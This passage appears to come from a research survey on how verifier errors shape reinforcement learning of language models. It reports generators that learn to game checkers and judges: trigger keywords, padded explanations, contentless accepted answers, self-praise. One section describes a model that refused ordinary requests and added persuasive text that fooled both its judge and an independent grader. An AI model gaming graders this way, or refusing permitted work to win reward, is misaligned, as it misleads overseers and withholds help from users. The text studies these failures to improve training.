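Accuracy climbs to 96% before the exploit takes over, because an exploit scores only slightly more than a correct answer. The verifier's average score rises throughout. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the exploit would have no advantage and accuracy would stay above 99%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a continuous model of training and derives general conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. It also demonstrates the effect in a language model.

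### Same knowledge, different errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals. Their checker had the right answer to every problem in every run. They varied only the errors that they added to its verdicts, and then tested the models on 500 new problems (all figures are percentages):

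| Errors added to the checker | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| None | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the right answer | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
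| Accepts anything with a harmless keyword | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts anything with a keyword tied to bad working | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Errors that the generator could trigger made accuracy level off too low or collapse. Qwen's best and worst results were 85 points apart, even though both used the same answer key.

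The two keywords had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. One simply opened an otherwise normal solution. The other went with code that nothing ran and an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give answer $y_i$. In about 60 further runs, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger, common phrases with a negative $C$ led to collapse. Phrases with a positive $C$ led to a plateau, because nearly every answer soon earned the reward and the scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ mostly disappeared as the model learned to solve the problems.

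The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. When the checker tolerated near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the generator ended up worse. The harmful keyword's reliability also mattered, since training no longer collapsed completely when the keyword worked only 80% of the time, and at 50% the generator didn't exploit it at all.

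With the harmless keyword, Qwen scored 21 points lower at pass@1 but only one point lower at pass@16. The better checker made the model more consistent but barely changed what it could get right in 16 attempts. This doesn't hold for every generator, since OLMo still had a gap of almost 14 points at pass@16.

A checker can even lack some knowledge without harming training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by naming the factors behind them, which a program can compute exactly. The model's true score started at 0.731 and rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs with the exact checker. With one rule deleted from the checker's copy of the policy, two runs did about as well, ending at 0.875 and 0.840. The incomplete checker gave many explanations the wrong score but still ranked them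 nearly correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on the ranking.

An over-generous checker did much more damage because it did not penalise irrelevant factors, so the model padded its explanations with them. By the end, it scored the explanations at 0.940 on average, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the comparison with different software and models. The over-generous checker did worse than the exact one in all ten repeats, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22, and they could not explain why it had shrunk.

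The same problem can arise when the judge is a language model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that scored answers against a rubric. In some runs they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four kinds of bonus on each of two datasets, and Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, beginning between steps 68 and 478.

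On HealthBench, the generator scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with each of the three bonuses it exploited, it scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. The judge and the rubrics were the same each time, so a bias alone can make the generator's score differ by up to 11 points between two verifiers with equal medical knowledge. The generator found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, presumably because training rewarded the feature along with the good answers.

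### Occasional access to a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. For the keyword that had caused collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker at every second step.

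In most of these runs, the generator kept using the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, so the flawed checker accepted everything and no longer provided a learning signal. From then on, nearly all the learning came from the steps that used the perfect checker.

This is a graded series of doses, but the dose is the share of steps with reliable verdicts rather than how much the verifier knows. One kind of error produces a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, and the other produces a threshold somewhere between 10% and 50%. Supplying reference answers for a growing share of training questions could produce either shape if the references mainly stopped an exploit.

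### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics and training settings were the same for both. The weak judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were false acceptances, especially in science, where it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

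To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the generator on 300 questions per subject every 25 steps. For criteria the judge had just begun to credit, they calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points for generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak medical judge.

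Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because a generator that has stopped improving earns little new credit that it deserves, while the judge still makes new mistakes at every checkpoint. The share of wrong credit then goes up without any new exploit. But exploitation must explain some of the rise, because the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off.

The mistakes suggest that the strong judge's advantage was mostly not medical or scientific knowledge. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, it credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the right one. Avoiding the last kind of mistake may take subject knowledge, but the others look more like careless reading. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one,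 in nearly the same proportions.

HealthBench provided a separate test of the two medical generators, with GPT-4.1 as the marker:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.010 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.035 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.034 |
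| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.039 |

The measured effect of the better judge depends almost entirely on when training stops. There is no effect at step 50, a difference of 0.010 at step 200, and a difference nearly four times as large at step 450. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run gives a difference of 0.027. Each judge had only one run, so the difference at step 200 could be noise.

About 0.015 of the final difference comes from the weak run's decline after its peak, which is damage from the weak judge and not a benefit of the strong one. Another 0.013 comes from the strong run's continued improvement after step 200, which is harder to interpret. The generator may have been learning something from the strong judge, or the weak run might have improved just as much if its generator had not started exploiting the weak judge.

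Ratings made without the rubric suggest that the strong judge's only advantage was that training with it did less damage. On 78.4% of questions, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the medical generator trained with the strong judge. Overall quality, rated on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even with the strong judge, the panel's rating for factual correctness in medicine fell from 4.85 to 4.00, perhaps partly because the answers had become longer and made more claims. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge had passed on much medical knowledge.

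### Accurate judges that fail in training

A more accurate verifier is not always harder to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and used a small language model to recheck answers the rules rejected. They tested the small model before and after fine-tuning it on examples of correct marking. On a test set of such rejected answers, fine-tuning raised its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 49% to 62% and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 68% to 73%.

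The generator nevertheless did worse with the fine-tuned verifier. It learned to produce responses that had almost no content but that the verifier accepted, and the training reward diverged from the reward GPT-4o would have given. At its best checkpoint, the generator averaged 55.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the untuned verifier and 55.0% with the rules alone. These scores do not reflect the damage later in the run. Huang and colleagues also trained with a verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning, and saw no such exploitation.

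Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain why accuracy is such a poor guide. A generator can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces and that the judge accepts. They therefore multiply how often the generator produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and call the result its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share that contain the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. One that appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step.

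They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 known patterns at controlled rates, then trained it with seven different judges. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the generator first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six. One judge, the fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues used, was more accurate than its untuned version on the generator's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the untuned version in only one. The untrained model almost never produced these patterns, so the experiment shows which exploit comes first but not how often exploitation would happen naturally.

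The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If extra knowledge halved the rate at which a judge accepted some pattern, the generator would take about twice as long to exploit it. In a 300-step experiment, a low-dose run that began exploiting the pattern at step 200 would look far worse than a high-dose run that would have done the same at step 400.

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. This complicates the comparison of questions by base coverage, because a better verifier could help most on hard questions just by blocking exploits. Here too, the most informative questions are those the generator could not answer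 at all before training.

More information doesn't necessarily make a judge harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to predict the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which they treated as the standard. Every generator trained with a judge that scored without reasoning eventually exploited it. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the exploitation and allowed a higher peak score. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised its agreement with the standard (100 is perfect) from 41.7 to 60.9 without fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 with it. Generators trained with the fine-tuned judge and rubrics still exploited it. But the rubrics had barely raised that judge's agreement, so this is not a strong test of whether information can help.

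### Policies that fool the marker

A generator can learn to fool both its judge and the independent marker meant to reveal exploitation. Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned before giving a score, and generators trained with these judges scored very well with GPT-OSS-120B, the independent marker. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded the judge that the refusal was right. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected, and the trick still worked after they rewrote the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B.

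The trick even worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this generator's answers over a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. The questions were different from those in training, and GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

Some of these results look very much like a dose-response curve. Judges trained to reason at low, medium and high effort scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 on agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, and the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the generators rose with the judges' effort. An experimenter who saw only those scores could conclude that training with better judges had led the generators to write better answers.

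GPT-OSS-120B was not really independent, because the judges had learned from its scores and written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out the reasoning, the generators fooled their own judges but not GPT-OSS-120B. The risk of shared biases is especially high in any experiment where one model both supplies the verifier's knowledge and grades the results.

Wang and colleagues found a milder case. A generator rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suggest that the marker happened to reward the habit the generator had picked up.

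### Telling exploitation from knowledge transfer

The most useful evidence is a plot of the training score and an independent score at every checkpoint, for every dose. If the model is exploiting a low-dose verifier, the gap between the two scores grows as training continues. A constant gap is much less worrying. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which faulty software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common over 800 steps.

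The timing of the dose effect also helps distinguish the two explanations. Exploits take time to develop, so if they explain the effect, early checkpoints should show little difference between doses. The difference should appear when the low-dose run's two scores begin to separate, and that run may then fall below its earlier peak. If better picking explains the effect, the difference should appear early, because accurate verdicts speed up learning from the start.

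A late difference could come from exploitation or from learning new facts by elimination, since both are slow. If learning is the cause, the low-dose run should level off without declining, and the high-dose run should keep gaining on the questions for which its verifier had extra knowledge. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues fit exploitation better, at least for the part of the difference that comes from the weak run's decline.

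They also offer a check that needs no panel. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the experimenter measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. Within each run, this difference shrank as the panel's scores rose (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's own score did not show when the panel's scores peaked, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

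One run per dose is not enough, because exploitation depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. At that rate, three runs would all avoid collapse one time in eight, so an experimenter could mistake an inadequate low-dose verifier for an adequate one.

The same study suggests a more direct test, which is to make a low-dose verifier harder to exploit without giving it more subject knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned their judge only to reject exploits it had previously accepted. The average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. If a low-dose verifier hardened this way trains generators as good as those from a high-dose verifier, exploitation explains the original difference. If the high-dose generators are still better, knowledge becomes a more likely explanation,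 but not a certain one, because hardening doesn't remove every exploit. A further search found new ones that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

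## Calibration, reward spread and style preferences

Two verifiers with the same knowledge can train a generator to different levels of performance, even if it never learns to exploit them. The verifiers may differ in how confident their scores are, how widely they spread scores across answers to the same question, which style they prefer, and how many mistakes they share with the generator. Giving a verifier more knowledge can change all of these, so an experimenter needs to know which ones affect training and how to correct for them.

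### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers turn out to be correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Here is an imaginary judge's record on 100 answers:

| Score | Answers with that score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 20% | 0 |

This judge is overconfident about the answers it scores highest. Weighting each gap by the share of answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.11. Since 49 of the 100 answers are correct, a judge that scored every answer at 0.49 would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

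GRPO removes some kinds of miscalibration automatically when it subtracts the group's average score (centring) and divides by the standard deviation (scaling). Suppose a calibrated judge would score four answers to a question at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The other judges in the table distort these scores:

| Judge | Scores | After centring | After centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
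| 0.1 too high throughout | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Half the spread | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | +0.15, +0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Too confident about all but the worst | 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.2 | +0.21, +0.16, +0.11, −0.49 | +0.75, +0.57, +0.40, −1.72 |
| Too confident about the third only | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2 | +0.18, −0.03, +0.28, −0.43 | +0.65, −0.09, +1.03, −1.59 |

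Centring removes a constant offset, even one that differs from question to question, and scaling removes a uniform stretching or compression of the scores. Neither step removes overconfidence that varies between answers. The judge that is too confident about all but the worst answer still ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives the third answer, which is probably wrong, a positive advantage.

Scaling can also amplify noise. If the four scores are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, it turns differences of a hundredth into advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) omits scaling for this reason. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that scaling also makes the generator overconfident when it learns to predict uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments.

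Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, came close to varying calibration alone. They built two judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and no reference answers. The plain judge's score was the probability the model assigned to the option "correct" as its next token. The other judge added a component trained for decision-making, a product of the company where both researchers work. They corrected both judges' calibration in the same way, using answers from other models, and then used each judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics.

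On the generator's own answers, the plain judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141, and the better-calibrated judge had 0.074. The generator's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.5% with the plain judge and to 76.8% with the better-calibrated one. The 1.3-point difference comes from single runs and could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Accuracy reached 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards.

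The difference may have been small for two reasons. The plain judge's average score was 0.09 to 0.13 below the generator's true accuracy, so most of its error was in the same direction, and centring removes whatever part of that was constant. In 57% of groups, the eight answers were also all right or all wrong, which left little for either judge to distinguish. Even if the 1.3-point difference is real, it might not be due to calibration, because the better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately. When only one answer in a group was correct, that judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the plain judge.

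*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in a less controlled comparison. It compared two verifiers of software repairs that improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first verifier but collapsed when the second was used. The second had about three times the calibration error, but it was also worse at scoring working repairs above broken ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, was 0.095 lower. Either fault could have caused the collapse. Neither showed up in the best-of-N results, which depend only on which candidate scores highest.

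*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, so such overlap is common. But Shum and colleagues' results suggest a way to vary calibration largely by itself. They trained verifiers on the same amount of data while changing the ratio of successful to failed repairs from 2:1 to 1:8. ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. They tested these verifiers on selection but not in training.

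The usual remedy for miscalibration is to fit a correction on labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a Platt fit,

$$r = \sigma(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b)$$

where $p$ is the raw score, logit converts it to log-odds and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. The number $b$ shifts the scores and $a$ stretches them, and about 100 labelled answers are enough to estimate both. With a positive $a$, however, the fit never changes the order of the answers, and it mostly corrects the kinds of error that GRPO removes anyway. Uneven confidence needs a correction that treats different kinds of answers differently, such as separate fits for long and short ones.

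A fit can also fail on new material. One based on mathematics worsened the plain judge's calibration in all four other subjects that Agnihotri and Kapoor tried. Their own judge became better calibrated in all four but remained overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% of such answers in mathematics. They attribute this to missing knowledge, because a judge that only reads a program can't see every case in which the program fails. Calibration therefore depends partly on how much the judge knows, so experimenters should measure it again at each dose.

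### Reward spread

An accurate verifier can train a generator slowly if it scores all of the generator's answers nearly alike. For example, two verifiers might both rank four answers correctly. The first gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The second gives them 0.52, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.48, which are the same scores squeezed towards 0.5 by a factor of 20. If the training algorithm only subtracts the mean score, the best answer gets an advantage of +0.40 from the first verifier and +0.02 from the second.

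When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, the squeezed verifier also leads to a worse final result. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the earlier formula, the wide scores multiply the odds of the best answer over the worst by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, while the squeezed scores multiply them by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. They define the reward variance for a question $x$ as

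$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x))^2\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator and $\bar{r}(x)$ its average score on that question. They prove that the time needed to raise the generator's true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of −1/3. The squeezed verifier's variance is 400 times smaller than the other's, so its lower bound on training time is about seven times higher.

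To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions and treated the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as true quality. One verifier ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the generator's answers correctly, but their scores varied more, with variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The generator improved much more slowly with the perfect ranker than with less accurate models. Early in training, it even improved more with a less accurate reward model than with ArmoRM's uncompressed scores, which had a variance of 0.256.

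After one pass through the data, the generator's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with the verifier's variance and at −0.28 with the verifier's accuracy on the generator's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, at 0.94, though these figures are rough because there were only six verifiers. Accuracy mattered more later on, because generators trained with the less accurate verifiers stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

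These runs used RLOO, which centres scores without scaling them. GRPO's scaling would undo an even squeeze like the one in the example, but it can't restore differences that the verifier has rounded away. The squeezed scores all become 0.5 when rounded to the nearest tenth. Scaling also can't remove noise. If a judge's scores vary by 0.02 from one reading to the next, the squeezed scores often change order but the wide ones don't.

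The spread also depends on the generator. A verifier may separate one model's answers clearly and score another's nearly alike. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several generators and found that the best verifier for one generator was not always the best for another. In best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfect ranker is always optimal, however close together its scores are. If two verifiers select equally well but train generators of different quality, the cause may therefore be a difference in their spread or calibration.

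Reward spread is not just a nuisance, because knowledge creates it. A calibrated verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should give them all the same score. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average squared difference between a calibrated verifier's scores and the truth (1 or 0), known as the Brier score, is

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

When half the answers are correct, the scores of a calibrated verifier with no knowledge have a variance of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25, while those of one with complete knowledge have a variance of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0. So a wider spread on the same answers means more knowledge if the verifiers are calibrated, but otherwise it may only mean that a verifier tends to give extreme scores. Fitting the calibration separately at each dose makes it easier to distinguish greater knowledge from more extreme scoring.

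The form of the verdict can also change the reward spread while the judge's knowledge stays the same. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares true/false verdicts with 0-to-10 ratings from the same judges. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and fewer groups with identical scores in seven. With ratings, the generator then scored higher in seven of eight comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but in only three of eight with the other judge.

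A judge's written rating also doesn't show how close the judge came to choosing another number. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a judge that compared the same correct and incorrect attempts 100 times on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave them equal ratings 88 times. Averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, removed every tie and put the correct attempt ahead 69 times. A 20-point scale raised this to 77. But finer scores can also reveal a verifier's stylistic preferences, as the 0-to-10 rating did in the retrieval experiment.

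### The accuracy paradox

Before researchers studied reward variance in this way, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that generators did best with moderately accurate reward models, rather than the most accurate ones. The generators were three sizes of T5, an older language model, trained to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models judged relevance, factuality or completeness and came from different stages of training. Their accuracy ranged, for example, from 49% to 69% for relevance and from 64% to 77% for factuality.

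Chen and colleagues suggest that generators overfit to the most accurate reward models. The result may also partly reflect grading errors, since the independent models that graded the generators were only 70% to 78% accurate, less than one percentage point above the best reward models used in training. Reward variance could explain part of the result. For relevance and completeness, the best reward model gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less varied scores.

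Later work has confirmed that accuracy alone predicts training results poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured accuracy in several ways, including one that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. That measure usually predicted the generator's improvement better, but no measure had a correlation with improvement above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

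They also explain how a correct score can slow learning. In their simplest model, training pushes up an answer $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

so common answers get a stronger push than rare ones. Suppose the generator gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the verifier correctly scores these 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.44. The push is then 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. The generator soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, and the excellent one becomes even rarer. If the verifier mistakenly scored the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer would get a positive push.

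Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only full success taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both methods tended to work. They also found cases where half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

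A verifier that knows enough to recognise a half-right answer may train a generator more slowly than one that rejects it outright. The dose-response curve could then fall even though each added dose of knowledge makes the scores more accurate. An experimenter can detect this by counting fully correct and partly correct answers separately during training.

### Style, length and references

A reference answer shows the verifier a tone, length and layout as well as facts. Suppose the reference is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1783". The wrong answer "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1784" shares seven of its eight words, while the correct answer "1783, in Paris" shares only three. A verifier that rewards resemblance to the reference would therefore prefer the wrong answer.

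In the prompt comparison by Shi and colleagues, the matching prompt read, "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." One of their tests, LLMBar-Adversarial, pairs a response that follows the instructions with one that doesn't but looks better on the surface. Eleven judges averaged 67.8% on this test without references, 74.1% with the matching prompt and 74.9% with a prompt that also asked about accuracy. On ordinary pairs from the same collection, matching raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Comparing answers with a good example seems to make superficial appeal less likely to mislead judges, probably because the example also shows what the instructions require.

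Some researchers reward resemblance directly. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues (2025) that uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, as the reward for instruction following. The table shows how many points their own ROUGE and BERTScore rewards added after the generator had imitated the references, compared with language-model judges:

| Reward | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
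|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 2.5 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| BERTScore | 4.9 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Judge without references | 13.6 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| Judge with references | 19.2 | 16.5 | 21.2 | 17.6 |

Counting words shared with the references (ROUGE) produced about 60% of the gain that a judge with references did on Arena-Hard, but only 10% to 13% on AlpacaEval. One possible reason is that AlpacaEval scores correct for answer length, which would remove some of the credit for copying the references' typical length. However, shared words can also be correct names and numbers, so the ROUGE gains are not purely a matter of style.

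Larger verifiers may depend less on length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same generator and training recipe. With the 7B reward model, the generator tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With the 72B model, length was much more stable. The largest reward model also gave the best results on Arena-Hard with style control, which adjusts scores statistically for style, so at least part of its advantage did not come from style. But a simple comparison of the 7B and 72B models would attribute to knowledge any improvement that came from a weaker preference for length.

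Longer answers are not always a sign of bias. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, average length grew from 837 tokens to 1,049 with the answer key and 1,056 with the better-calibrated judge, but barely changed with the plain judge or random rewards. The answer key did not reward length itself, so the extra text probably reflects longer reasoning. A run with an exact checker can therefore show how much longer to expect answers to get as a model learns the task.

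Correcting the final scores for length and format does not undo the effect of style on training. An experimenter can reduce that effect by giving the verifier a bare answer or a list of facts instead of a model essay. If the task needs full reference answers, the experimenter can rewrite the same facts in several styles and check whether the generator's gains change.

### Errors shared by verifier and generator

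A judge without a reference answer can't catch a mistake it would make itself, and models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Suppose two judges are equally knowledgeable. Each rejects 20% of the generator's correct answers and is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong. Each accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. One judge is from the generator's own family and makes the same mistake 60% of the time when both are wrong, so it accepts 30% of wrong answers and has a $J$ of 0.5. The other is unrelated to the generator and makes the same mistake 20% of the time when both are wrong, so it accepts 10% of wrong answers and has a $J$ of 0.7.

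Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a statistic called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions, computed from the probabilities they give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are 80% accurate on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

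Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Even after controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The bias extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from another developer doesn't necessarily remove it.

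Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found the corresponding pattern when a verifier selects answers. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept answering until the verifier accepted. Verifiers from other model families helped most, other models from the generator's own family helped less, and self-checking helped least. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Shared errors may not explain all of this, because Qwen3 models already check their work in 96% of their answers, so a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to find.

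*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise reports that a panel of models from other families selected better answers than the generator's own model on all seven benchmarks. But a panel pools several judgments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity to the generator. Neither study trained a generator with the verifiers' scores.

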